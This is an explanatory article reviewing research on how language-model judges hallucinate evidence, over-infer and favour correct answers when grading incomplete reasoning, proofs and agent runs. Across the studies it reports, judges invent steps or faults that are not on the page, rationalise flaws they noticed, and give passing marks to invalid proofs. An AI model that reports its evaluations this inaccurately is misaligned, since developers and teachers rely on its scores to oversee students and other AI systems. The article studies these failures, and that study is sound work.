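# Hallucinated evidence and over-inference when language models judge incomplete reasoning

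## What does it mean to judge reasoning that is only partly visible?

Hallucinated evidence and over-inference are two errors that large language models make when assessing written reasoning. A model hallucinates evidence when it reports a step, statement or fault that the text does not contain. It over-infers when it draws too strong a conclusion from something the text does contain. Both errors are more likely when the reasoning is incomplete, because the model must decide how to treat the part it cannot see.

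Researchers call a model in this role a judge. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) defines a judge as a powerful model paired with a prompt that holds the judging instructions, and tests 37 models with five prompt designs to find the pairings that agree best with people. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines it as a function that takes samples and an evaluation context and returns an evaluation. Under either definition, the instructions are part of the judge, so the same model with a new prompt is in effect a new judge. The output can have three parts, according to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025): a result such as a score or label, an explanation, and feedback on how to improve the text. The score can be right even when the explanation cites a line that isn't in the text.

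Teachers and testing bodies use judges for grading. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) cites studies of short answers, reading comprehension and essays in which model scores agreed reasonably well with human scores when the task was structured and the criteria were explicit. AI developers use judges to score other models' output, and feed the scores back into training. They also use judges to review agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. Researchers use judges to label data and check other people's annotations, which social scientists call coding. Much of this work involves a reasoning trace, the written steps by which a person or model reaches an answer. A model's trace is also called its chain of thought.

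### How steps go missing

Writers skip steps when they are in a hurry or when a step seems obvious. Experimenters also delete steps to find out whether a judge notices. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) does this with worked solutions.

Software can also lose steps before the judge sees them. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined a program that turned the logs of agents' runs into text for a judge. The program copied the agents' messages but left out every structured tool call, the field in which an agent records the action it is taking. Of the 60 steps the judge had to assess, 53 came out blank. The pipeline's checks all passed, including a comparison of file hashes, which can show that a file has not changed since its hash was recorded but not that the file was complete to begin with.

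When a second model condenses a long chain of thought into a paragraph, a judge that reads only the paragraph cannot tell whether a check missing from it was also missing from the original.

Even a fully preserved transcript can omit part of the reasoning, because some reasoning is never put into words. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) cites evidence that reasoning models often leave out factors they use, and that people may lack direct introspective access to the processes behind their own judgments.

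A step may be missing from the text because a pupil left it out or because a file converter dropped it, and the judge may not be able to tell which from the text alone. Whatever the cause, the judge can safely say "The text does not show a multiplication", but "She did not multiply" could be wrong.

### One line of working, five comments

Suppose a pupil is asked how much a customer pays for 14 pens at $3 each with a voucher for $6 off the total. The answer is 14 × 3 − 6 = 36. The pupil writes only "14 pens, so 36". Here are five comments a judge might make.

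| Comment | What kind of comment it is |
|---|---|
| She does not show the multiplication. | Supported by the text |
| She probably multiplied and then subtracted. | Hedged inference |
| She understands discounts in general. | Over-inference |
| She wrote "42 − 6 = 36". | Hallucinated evidence for her |
| Her second line is wrong. | Hallucinated evidence against her |

The guess about multiplying and subtracting is an instance of gap-filling, in which the judge supplies a missing step and credits it to the writer. The guess is decent, since 36 is an unlikely number to hit by accident. But six dollars is the price of two pens, so she may instead have subtracted two pens from the fourteen and worked out 12 × 3. She may also have copied the answer from her neighbour. The word "probably" allows for these possibilities, and without it the comment would be an over-inference.

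Crediting the student with a general grasp of discounts goes much further. A grader who does this starts from real evidence, her correct answer to a discount problem, but mistakenly credits understanding she never stated. Her one correct answer involved a fixed sum off, so it is very weak evidence that she could take 15% off a coat.

The comment that quotes "42 − 6 = 36" is harder to catch, because the equation is true and she may even have thought it. But the number 42 appears nowhere in her work. The remark about her second line also refers to something she didn't write, since her work has only one line. It is also a false alarm, meaning that it reports a fault in reasoning that has none. Someone who sees only the judge's comments would have no reason to doubt either of them.

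Searching the text for the thing reported is enough to catch hallucinated evidence. Catching over-inference takes more thought, because it means asking whether she could have written exactly these words if the conclusion were false. The answer is plainly yes for "she understands discounts in general." It is also yes, though less obviously, for "she multiplied and then subtracted," which is why the comment needs its hedge.

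Wang makes a related distinction between producing a plausible rationale for a decision and explaining the decision. An explanation needs evidence that favors it over rival explanations. In the pens case, a teacher could get such evidence by changing the voucher to $7, which is no longer the price of a whole number of pens, and watching what the pupil does, but not by rereading "14 pens, so 36".

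### When filling a gap is good reading

Still, people leave things out all the time, and a reader who never filled the gaps would understand very little. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle advised speakers to rely on their listeners to fill them. To show that Dorieus won a contest with a crown for a prize, a speaker need only say that he won at the Olympic games. Everybody knows that the prize there is a crown, so listeners add that premise themselves.

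Logicians came to use Aristotle's word enthymeme for an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. It is doubtful that Aristotle meant this. Christof Rapp (2022) points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brevity of the Enthymeme* that Aristotle's advice to be brief does not require leaving out anything the logic needs. The pupil's line is an enthymeme of a sort, since it mentions neither the price nor the voucher. No sensible marker would object, because both are in the problem, which the pupil and the marker can see. The missing multiplication is a different kind of gap. The marker can supply it just as easily, but the exercise may be meant to test whether the pupil can do it.

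The philosopher David Lewis described something similar in conversation. When someone remarks that all Fred's children are asleep, listeners who did not know Fred had children usually don't protest, and everyone then takes it for granted that he has some. Lewis (1979) named this "accommodation" in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*. In his account, when a remark is acceptable only with a certain presupposition, that presupposition comes into being, within limits and provided nobody objects. The linguist Lauri Karttunen had already written in 1974 that a listener is "entitled and expected" to extend the context in this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on presupposition.

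Accommodation is a contentious topic, according to the same article, and one of the disputes bears on judges. A listener who hears "John read a book about Schubert and wrote to the author" gathers that there is an author and that this author wrote the book John read. On a strict account, accommodation supplies only the existence of an author, and the link to John's book is a further inference. Filling in the pens calculation looks more like the further inference, because the judge gets the 42 from arithmetic and nothing in the wording of "14 pens, so 36" requires it.

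Accommodation also changes what people take for granted, but not what was actually said. A listener might reasonably believe that Fred has children, but would be wrong to report that the speaker said the words "Fred has children." Hallucinated evidence often involves the same mistake. Madiraju found that when models were asked a question about a short passage and the question contained an invented premise, they sometimes presented the premise as something the passage stated. It was defensible to accept the premise for the sake of the question, but not to attribute it to the passage.

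Lewis contrasted conversation with baseball, in which a batter may walk to first base after four balls. A batter who walks after three has broken the rules, and his walking does not change the count to four. A marking scheme that gives a point for showing the multiplication works like baseball, since a correct answer does not change the fact that the line is missing. Lewis's proviso about objections also applies, because a marker is supposed to object to small gaps that most people would let pass in conversation.

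Readers of arguments practise a similar generosity when they follow the principle of charity and prefer the interpretation that makes the most sense of what someone wrote. Neil Wilson introduced the principle in 1959 as a rule for deciding what a name refers to, which was to choose the individual that makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. W. V. Quine applied it to translation, and Donald Davidson held that we cannot understand other people at all unless we take them to be right about most things. Trudy Govier, in *A New Approach to Charity*, thinks this far too strong. She uses a scale from Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett that runs from not assuming in advance that people are irrational to never interpreting them as irrational, and places herself about halfway along it. Under her moderate charity, when context, wording and the other indicators favour several readings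 equally, the reader should break the tie by taking the one that yields the most plausible argument.

If the pupil's 3 were smudged and could pass for an 8, a marker applying moderate charity would read 36 rather than 86. The marker would be choosing between two readings of what the pupil wrote, which doesn't justify adding a line that the pupil didn't write.

Govier's *The Problem of Missing Premises* also explains why a successful repair proves little about what the writer meant. Any argument becomes valid if the reader adds "if these premises are true, then so is the conclusion". Many other fillers are always possible too, so finding one that works is no sign that the writer had it in mind. She suspects that readers confuse whether the repaired argument is clear with whether it is faithful to the original, and she compares this to taking the beauty of a portrait as proof of a likeness.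 A judge that turns "14 pens, so 36" into three tidy lines of working has produced a clear solution, but that solution is the judge's own.

In *Don’t Feed The Trolls* (2014), Scott Aikin and John Casey call improving someone's argument in this way the iron man, by analogy with the straw man. In one of their examples, a student objects that nobody could reason about justice while knowing nothing about themselves. The professor replies by crediting him with a worked-out point about how social relations make us who we are, though the student meant nothing so definite. Aikin and Casey think the reply is good teaching because it shows the student where his remark could lead, but they add that a teacher who always does this ends up doing the students' thinking for them. The reply would be a very inaccurate assessment of what the student had understood. They also describe the hollow man, an invented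 silly position attributed to a vaguely identified opponent, which is the closest human parallel to the non-existent second line.

How much to fill in therefore depends on what the reader is trying to find out. Govier's *A Dialogic Exercise* presents the disagreement as a dialogue. Charmides wants to know whether the conclusion is true, so he feels free to strengthen the argument with anything relevant. Lysis wants to know how good the argument is as this person put it forward, and so stays much closer to what the person offered. Likewise, a judge checking whether $36 is the right price can add anything relevant, but one grading the pupil should stay close to the reasoning the pupil gave.

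### The instruction decides what counts as an error

The pupil's work should pass if the question is whether the answer follows, because $36 follows from the problem, but it should fail if the question is whether every step is shown. Both verdicts are correct because they answer different questions. The first question is also imprecise, since it doesn't say what the answer must follow from. The answer follows from the problem and her line together, but not from her line alone, which doesn't include a price.

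This complicates some of the research, such as Madiraju's deletion experiment, in which the judges passed most solutions that lacked a required step. The judges were asked only whether the answer followed, and Madiraju accepts that passing such a solution is defensible when a reader can work out the missing step from the rest. Those verdicts would be errors only if the judges had been told to check for completeness.

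The wording of a judge's instructions can change its verdict on the same text. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) wrote correct runs for a simulated customer-service desk, then inserted single faults, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. Some of these faults left the agent's final reply to the customer unchanged. The judge, a small open model (Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters), flagged all of those faults and none of the 100 clean runs when told to check each step. When it saw the same steps but was told to assess only the reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty runs and on their clean counterparts fell from 100 percentage points to 69. The size of the effect may not carry over, since this is one model in one artificial setting. The missed faults are also hard to call mistakes, because the judge had not been asked to look for them.

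Some prompts tell the judge how to handle missing information. One of Mohammadi's judges, which saw only the customer's request and the final reply, was instructed not to treat unseen steps as evidence of failure. The prompts in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) depend on what the judge can access. If it has tools for inspecting the recording of an agent's run, the prompt tells it to check the recording rather than infer anything from a thin account. If it has only the agent's own reasoning and code, the prompt tells it to say when these can't settle a question.

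That last response, saying that the text does not settle the matter, is called abstention. Xia and colleagues let judges answer "yes", "no" or "cannot decide". A judge should abstain when asked "did she multiply before she subtracted?", because the page does not show the order of her steps, but not when asked "is every step shown?", which can be answered from the page. A judge limited to "yes" or "no" has to guess the order, and readers cannot tell that guess from a finding.

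### Measuring a judge

Once the question is fixed, researchers can sort a set of solutions into flawed and sound and count how often a judge flags each kind. The detection rate, also known as recall or sensitivity, is the share of flawed solutions that the judge flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound solutions that it flags. Balanced accuracy averages the judge's success on the two groups:

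balanced accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

If a judge flags 80 of 100 flawed solutions and 30 of 100 sound ones, its detection rate is 0.80, its false-alarm rate is 0.30, and its balanced accuracy is (0.80 + (1 − 0.30)) / 2 = 0.75. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 on average, and flagging everything or nothing also gives 0.5.

A detection rate alone can badly mislead. In Mohammadi's study, a smaller judge, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also flagged all 100 clean ones, so its balanced accuracy was just under 0.5.

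The judge that saw only the request and the reply had detection rates between 34% and 76% on the four types of fault that left the reply unchanged. For these faults, it read the same text as in the clean run, so it could not have detected them. The percentages show only how often it flagged that kind of case, whether or not there was a fault. Mohammadi therefore recommends comparing each faulty item with its own clean version and reporting the difference between the two flag rates.

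Balanced accuracy also does not account for how rare flaws are in real use. If the judge with a detection rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30 reviews 1,000 solutions, of which only 50 are flawed, it flags 40 of the flawed ones and 285 of the 950 sound ones, so about seven of every eight flags are wrong. Evaluations should also count abstentions separately. If "cannot decide" counts as not flagging, a judge that always abstains has a false-alarm rate of zero and a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as a judge that passes every solution.

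All these figures measure only the verdict, not the reason for it. Suppose the question is whether every step is shown, and a judge fails "14 pens, so 36", saying that the second line is wrong. The work does lack a step, so this counts as a correct detection. Xia and colleagues similarly observe of their own judges that an error flag does not show whether the assessed action was in the text at all. To find hallucinated evidence, someone has to read the judge's explanation and check whether each thing it cites is on the page.

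## Do judges notice when a step is missing or a fact is invented?

Judges often overlook both missing steps and invented facts, and missing steps seem harder to catch. In several experiments, they gave high marks to solutions with large gaps and passed proofs that experts had failed. They also reported faults in sound solutions. Which of these mistakes a judge makes depends a good deal on what it is prompted to look for.

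### Completeness scores for solutions with steps removed

Omission blindness is the failure to notice that something required is missing. A direct test is to remove steps from a complete solution and ask a judge how complete the result is. Mittal and Arike (2026) did this in *C2-Faith* using PRM800K, a public collection of model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems. Human annotators had labelled each step good, neutral or wrong. Mittal and Arike kept 450 solutions in which every step was labelled good, with a median length of 13 steps.

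They then deleted 10, 30, 50 or 70% of the steps in the middle region of each solution, which runs from 30% to 90% of the way through. In a 13-step solution, that region is steps 4 to 11. The 70% setting removes six of those eight steps, or a little under half of the whole solution, so the judge sees steps 1 to 3, two steps from the middle, and steps 12 and 13.

The judge read the problem and the shortened solution, then scored from 0 to 4 how much of the reasoning needed to reach the answer was there. A 4 means all of it, a 3 means most of the relevant steps, and a 2 means some steps, with several important ones missing. In the prompt's examples, which use a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4, a solution containing only "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets a 2, and one that works through 3² + 4² without mentioning the Pythagorean theorem gets a 3.

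The three judges were DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, all from 2025. For comparison, Mittal and Arike had GPT-4.1 produce reference scores under the same rubric, this time giving it the original solution and a list of the removed steps.

| Middle steps deleted | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| 30% | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 | 3.06 |
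| 50% | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 | 2.44 |
| 70% | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 | 2.17 |

With 70% of the middle steps deleted, the judges' average scores were still close to 3, or "most steps present". Their averages fell as more steps were deleted, but by less than the reference. Between the lowest and highest deletion settings, GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.87 and DeepSeek's by 0.61, while the reference fell by 1.30. The judges were also bad at telling which solutions the deletions had damaged most. Their rankings correlated with the reference at 0.33 at best, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. For DeepSeek at 10% deletion, the correlation was about zero.

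GPT-4.1 was both a judge and the source of the reference scores, so it could have favoured itself. Mittal and Arike reply that o4-mini's averages came closer to the reference than GPT-4.1's own did, which is evidence against strong favouritism. It may be a bigger problem that the reference grader saw a list of the removed steps. A grader with that list may mark down for missing steps that any reader could do in their head, and no human scored the shortened solutions to check. Every solution also had at least one step removed, so we can't tell what these judges would have given the intact versions. The trend within each judge is a safer finding because it doesn't depend on the reference. For a solution of typical length, the score fell by less than one point out of four when the number of missing steps rose from one to six.

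### False alarms in sound work

The same judges were much stricter when asked about errors. Mittal and Arike had a model rewrite one middle step of each solution so that it no longer followed from the steps before it. They gave the judges the whole altered solution and asked for the number of the first step that did not follow, or −1 if every step did. The judges reported an error in 88 to 94% of these solutions, but identified the right step in only 56 to 68%.

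Mittal and Arike then ran the test on the original solutions, in which human annotators had approved every step. GPT-4.1 reported an error in 54.9% of them, DeepSeek-V3.1 in 49.3% and o4-mini in 40.4%. The models' balanced accuracies were therefore only 0.67, 0.70 and 0.77.

These false alarms appear to be hallucinated evidence, because the judge points to a specific step and reports a fault that isn't there. But some may have arisen because the judge, as Mittal and Arike describe the test, saw only the solution and not the problem. A line that takes a number from the problem would then look unsupported. Rerunning the test with the problem included would show how many of the false alarms remain.

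Newer models also raise false alarms, and not only in mathematics. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, whether definitions based on an international standard were correct. Some definitions were intact, and others had a phrase removed or key words swapped. For example, in the standard, a hyperparameter is a variable that sets the structure of a neural network and how it learns. The shortened version leaves out the mention of a neural network.

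Most of the models reliably rejected the falsified definitions, but they also rejected many correct ones and sometimes made up reasons for doing so. A rejection from one of these models is therefore weak evidence that it noticed the missing phrase. Opus 4.6 was more lenient, and often accepted a definition even after recognising that something was wrong with it.

### Deleted steps compared with invented facts

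Madiraju gave the same judges three versions of worked solutions to school word problems: intact, with a required step deleted, and with a plausible but invented supporting fact added. For each solution, the judges decided whether the answer followed. The table gives the share of solutions that each judge marked invalid.

| Judge | Intact | Step deleted | Fact invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
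| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The judges passed between 78 and 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. Madiraju predicted that they would be more lenient towards invented facts than gaps, but reports that the prediction failed. The three smaller judges flagged invented facts and deleted steps at about the same rate. The comparison means little for Qwen2.5-3B, because it answered "valid" to 148 of 150 items. The largest judge flagged invented facts about six times as often as deleted steps, but still missed 70% of the invented facts.

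Madiraju's explanation is that a judge can find an inserted claim on the page, but can find a missing step only by working out what the solution should have contained. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, offers a similar explanation, that an omission leaves the judge nothing to cite. It is less clear that size made the largest judge better at spotting inventions, because that judge also ran at lower numerical precision and on different software from the rest, and only the smallest judge came from the same model family as the largest.

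A missing step that a reader can fill in is irrelevant to the question these judges were asked, but an invented fact matters because the solution then relies on something the problem didn't give. On this view, the largest judge followed the question more closely than the smaller ones did, and its 4.7% on missing steps is not clearly a failure. It also passed 70% of the invented facts, which is harder to excuse.

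### Why an invented number gets past a model that can see it is missing

In Madiraju's main experiment, the same four models answered questions instead of judging solutions. Each question came with a premise that the word problem did not support. Some premises were usable, meaning they supplied a number to calculate with, and others were inert.

One problem was about a man called Jones and gave no prices. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio" and asked for the total in dollars, the model replied that the problem contained no financial information and that the total could not be determined. When it began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42 without comment. The problem supports neither the birthplace nor the price, and the first reply shows that the model could tell a price was missing.

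The pattern held in all four models, whether or not the premise was about someone in the problem. When the premise was usable, the models objected that the question could not be answered 8 to 30 percentage points less often, and they answered it 9 to 37 points more often. For premises about a person in the problem, the objection rate fell from 85.3% to 55.3% for Gemma-4-E2B and from 90.7% to 78.7% for Gemma-4-26B. Madiraju counted objections by searching for phrases such as "cannot be determined" and checked only 40 responses by hand, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

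Answering $42 isn't necessarily a mistake, since nobody had told the models to reject premises that appeared only in the question. Madiraju accepts this and claims only that whether a model checks a premise depends heavily on whether it can use that premise. Judges may not do the same, since the largest judge was more suspicious of invented facts than of gaps.

Gemma-4-E2B's behavior in another test is harder to defend as cooperative reading. Madiraju either deleted one intermediate number from a chain of thought or replaced it with a wrong one. When the number came late in the chain, the model still reached the right answer 97.9% of the time after a deletion, but only 34.5% after a replacement. It flagged the wrong number in only 34% of cases. Unlike Jones's price, this number contradicted the problem, so the model could have caught it by checking.

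As a remedy, Madiraju had Gemma-4-E2B label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT before responding, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of contradictory questions that the model correctly labelled REJECT fell from 30% to 5%. This test used one prompt on one small model, so it doesn't rule out prompts of this kind.

### Judges that supply the missing rule themselves

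In ordinary mathematics, people can disagree about whether a step is too big. Formal logic settles the question, which makes it a good place to look for gap-filling. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, wrote puzzles that list numbered facts and rules, and told models to cite the ones they used at each step. In one puzzle, Rule 5 has this form:

Operational ∧ Dispensers → Controlled

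Under Rule 5, if Operational and Dispensers are true, so is Controlled. One model's solution established Operational in Step 1, and Dispensers was Fact 2. The model then cited these two and concluded Controlled, without citing Rule 5. The step is invalid as written because, without the rule, Operational and Dispensers could both be true while Controlled was false.

To check the step, Wu and colleagues used a language model to translate it into symbols and Prover9, an automatic theorem prover, to test whether the cited premises entail the conclusion. Prover9 rejected the step, while the language models acting as judges accepted it. When a different model's solution cited Rule 5 as well, Prover9 and the judges all accepted it.

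The judges' verdict is understandable because Rule 5 is in the puzzle, so Controlled does follow from the puzzle as a whole, just as the pupil's $36 follows once the marker looks up the price of a pen. But the instructions asked for citations, and a judge that adds the missing one is no longer grading the proof it was given.

Wu and colleagues call this a systematic bias, but their example can't establish that. They also report that language-model judges agreed with human annotators on 77 to 87% of steps, compared with about 98 to 99% for the system with the prover. However, the annotators were co-authors, and the figures don't show how many of the disagreements came from gap-filling. Some came from the reverse error, rejecting a valid step. In one case, the cited premises were that at least one of two things was true and that either would mean "not infected". "Not infected" follows from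 these premises, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, acting as a judge, called the step invalid, possibly because the solution combined several inferences in one line.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, found gap-filling in much harder material, model-written proofs for Olympiad-level problems. In one example, the proof omitted some necessary cases, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, made up the missing justification and passed the proof. In other cases the judge repeated the flawed argument and agreed with it. Naik and colleagues describe both failures as prevalent across all their models, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but give no counts. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% to 87.7%.

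One of their prompts tells the judge to repair the proof first, then fail it if the repair was more than trivial. With this prompt, GPT-OSS-120B caught the incomplete case analysis it had previously patched over. So the judge could find the gap, and its earlier mistake was treating its own repair as part of the proof.

### Credit for proofs that do not work

The most worrying examples come from university mathematics. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) contains 272 proof problems at upper-undergraduate and early-graduate level. Five models attempted each problem, and 48 experts graded the proofs. Seven models then graded the same proofs, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, which had written some of them. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and a proof passed at 0.9, which allows for a small oversight but not a logical error.

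The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick, the most lenient judge, passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of those the experts had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro passed the smallest share of the failed proofs, 38.0%. Some of the failed proofs were near misses, since an expert score of 0.75 counts as a fail.

A judge's overall pass rate can hide many of its mistakes, because wrongly accepted proofs offset wrongly rejected ones. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of proofs, closer to the experts' rate than any other judge, but it accepted 39.6% of the proofs the experts had failed and rejected 12.3% of those they had passed.

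Some proofs omitted a necessary assumption. One problem dealt with the dual of a graph drawn on a plane. The dual has a vertex for each region of the drawing and an edge crossing each original edge. The experts required the dual to have as many regions as the original graph has vertices, which is only guaranteed if the original is connected. For example, two separate triangles have six vertices and six edges, and divide the plane into three regions. Their dual has three vertices and six edges, so by Euler's formula it has 2 − 3 + 6 = 5 regions, not six. The experts gave 0.5 to proofs that never used connectedness. A Claude model gave one of these proofs 0.9 and praised its construction as mathematically sound.

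In another problem, the statement to be proved was false. One solver tried to prove it by claiming that polynomials in two variables over a field form a principal ideal domain, a ring in which every ideal can be generated by one element. They don't, because no single polynomial generates the ideal of all polynomials with zero constant term. The experts gave this proof zero. Gonzalez and colleagues report that nearly every leading judge gave 0.9 to submissions for this problem.

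GPT-5.2 Pro gave 0.25 or 0.5 to submissions that contained only the problem statement and an error message, and 0.25 to a proof about a partition problem when the question was about minimum spanning trees. These scores are too low to count as passes, so they don't affect the leniency figures above. The judge stated plainly in its comments that there was no proof, or that the proof was irrelevant, but said it gave credit for things like including the problem statement or being coherent. Gonzalez and colleagues asked for each explanation only after the judge had given its score, so these comments may not be the real reasons for the scores.

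Judges could also be stricter than the experts. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower on average than the experts did, which Gonzalez and colleagues attribute to penalties for routine steps that specialists leave unstated. A stricter rubric that emphasised textbook definitions and step-by-step derivations only reduced the share of expert-failed proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passed from 38.0% to 34.4%. The experts never graded under this rubric, so it is hard to say how much the figure should have changed.

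### Overlooking a gap or accepting a bad argument

A judge that passes "14 pens, so 36" may have overlooked a missing step, but the answer is still right. Passing "14 pens, so 38" is a mistake under any sensible marking scheme because the argument is invalid.

Mittal and Arike's deletion experiment is stronger evidence than Madiraju's that judges overlook missing steps, because only Mittal and Arike's prompt asked about completeness. Neither experiment shows that judges accept invalid arguments, because both deleted steps from correct solutions, which left the answers correct.

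Mittal and Arike's judges were fairly good at recognising an invalid step when they were told which step to check. In a separate test, the judges saw a solution only up to the rewritten step and had to say whether that step followed. GPT-4.1 rejected 82.7% of the rewritten steps, o4-mini 92.0% and DeepSeek-V3.1 94.7%. They also wrongly rejected 11.4%, 10.4% and 29.6% of the original steps, respectively. The same models gave scores of about 3 out of 4 to solutions with most of the middle missing.

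Gonzalez and colleagues provide the best evidence that judges accept invalid arguments, because adding a missing line cannot make a proof of a false statement valid. The LogicGraph example is borderline because the step is invalid as cited, but a reader can repair it with a rule from the puzzle. Naik and colleagues counted a proof as correct only if it received full marks, so their accuracy figures do not distinguish incomplete proofs from wrong ones.

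*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Some were unjustified uses of a lemma and others were imprecise notation. None of the 20 models tested matched the agreement between two human experts, which was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is a useful check on grading as a whole, but the score doesn't show which kind of error the models missed.

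To help separate the two failures, Madiraju suggests adding solutions with known errors, such as wrong arithmetic, and an explicit instruction to check that every step is there. A judge that rejects wrong arithmetic but accepts a missing step, even with that instruction, would be blind to omissions specifically. If it accepts everything, it may be approving solutions regardless of their content.

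## How does the final answer change what a judge claims to find?

Answer confirmation bias is a judge's tendency to approve bad reasoning because it reaches the answer the judge was given or worked out to be right. When a judge treats an answer as wrong, it often reports a faulty step in sound reasoning. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change only the answer or only the answer key.

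### Correct answers reached by bad reasoning

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built VAIR ("valid answer, invalid reasoning"), a collection of 1,001 mathematics solutions that have the right final answer but flawed reasoning. The problems range from school word problems to competition mathematics, and each solution contains one of four types of planted flaw. They released the study in June 2026 and revised it in November with newer models.

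One example in the grading instructions helps show what these are. In a class of 24, half the students are reading, a third are playing board games and the rest are catching up on homework. A sound solution finds 24 / 2 = 12 readers and 24 / 3 = 8 players, adds them to get 20, and subtracts 20 from 24 to get 4 students doing homework.

| Flaw | How it could look in this problem | Solutions in VAIR |
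|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | The working is the same, but the question gives no numbers | 258 |
| Missing reasoning | The working jumps from 12 and 8 straight to 4 | 228 |
| Shuffled reasoning | "24 − 20 = 4" comes first, before the lines that produce the 20 | 259 |
| Circular reasoning | The answer must be 4 because only 4 fits the class | 256 |

Nine reasoning models marked each solution from 0 to 3, with instructions to judge strictly by the validity of the reasoning. Sun and colleagues counted a flaw as detected if the mark was below 3. GPT o1, the oldest of the nine, detected 25.2% of the flaws, GPT 5 detected 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5 did best with 83.4%. The models could solve the same problems almost perfectly, so difficulty with the mathematics doesn't explain the missed flaws.

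The models gave full marks to 90.5% to 96.6% of sound solutions but to at most 2.6% of solutions with both bad reasoning and a wrong answer, so leniency alone does not explain their marks. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the wrong-answer solutions, and the judges might have recognised its style, so Sun and colleagues had it write 240 more that imitated the original solutions. Five of the models still caught 89% to almost 100% of these.

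This comparison can't show that the answer alone made the difference, because the flaws differed too. The wrong-answer solutions could contain any kind of mistake, such as an arithmetic error, which may be easier to spot than a line out of place. The accuracy figures also depend only on the mark, so a judge that lowered the mark for an invented fault would count as correct.

Sun and colleagues also recruited 195 adults in the United States and gave them the same marking scheme and examples. The participants noticed 74.5% of the flaws, more than GPT 5 but fewer than Claude Fable 5. They were only 6% worse at grading these solutions than at solving the problems, whereas the models showed a large gap. The comparison is loose because people worked on elementary problems and each marked only three flawed solutions, while the models also marked competition mathematics. A correct answer may also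 mislead people slightly, since they missed more flaws when the answer was right than when it was wrong.

People were near chance at noticing missing steps, which makes it harder to say how many of the models' passes were mistakes. The grading instructions list "logical leaps" among the faults that bring a mark down to 1, but none of the worked examples contains one. One example does show a shuffled solution getting a 1, so a judge that gives shuffled work full marks is contradicting an example in its prompt. Passing a skipped step is easier to defend, particularly if, as Madiraju allows, a reader can infer the step from the rest.

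Legal examiners can also disagree about whether to credit an unstated step. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reproduces the marks for a Thai bar-exam answer that reached the right conclusion without naming the decisive provision. One human examiner gave it 1 because of the omission, another gave it 7 and called the provision implicit, and a third gave it 8. Three language models gave it between 5.5 and 6. GPT-5.4 Pro noted the missing citation but still called the reasoning sound. This is only one answer, but the range of human marks suggests that people also credit unstated steps.

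### Overlooking a flaw and excusing it

To find out how bad reasoning got full marks, Sun and colleagues examined the judges' own chains of thought. Many judges solved the problem themselves first and then checked whether the student's answer matched. Others went through the solution line by line. The study sorts what the judges did with the flaw into three behaviours:

- In blind endorsement, the judge misses the flaw completely and approves the step.
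- In forced rationalisation, the judge notices something odd but invents a reason why it is acceptable.
- In strict rejection, the judge identifies the flaw and marks the solution down.

A problem about a cyclist named Henry shows how rationalisation works. Henry rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between the stops, and the answer is 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. The student's solution works out that 40 miles remain after the first stop and then, without using the 15 miles, states that he rode 25 miles between the stops.

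DeepSeek-R1 identified this omission but wrote that the student must have "internally used" the 15 miles to work out 40 − 15 = 25, called the omission minor, and gave full marks. This is gap-filling, and the judge stated its guess as fact.

In an example about matchbox cars, GPT 6 Astra went further and credited the student with an equation the student never wrote. This is hallucinated evidence, like quoting "42 − 6 = 36" from the pupil who wrote only "14 pens, so 36". DeepSeek-R1's comments at least stated that Henry's subtraction was not written out, so a reader would know about the gap.

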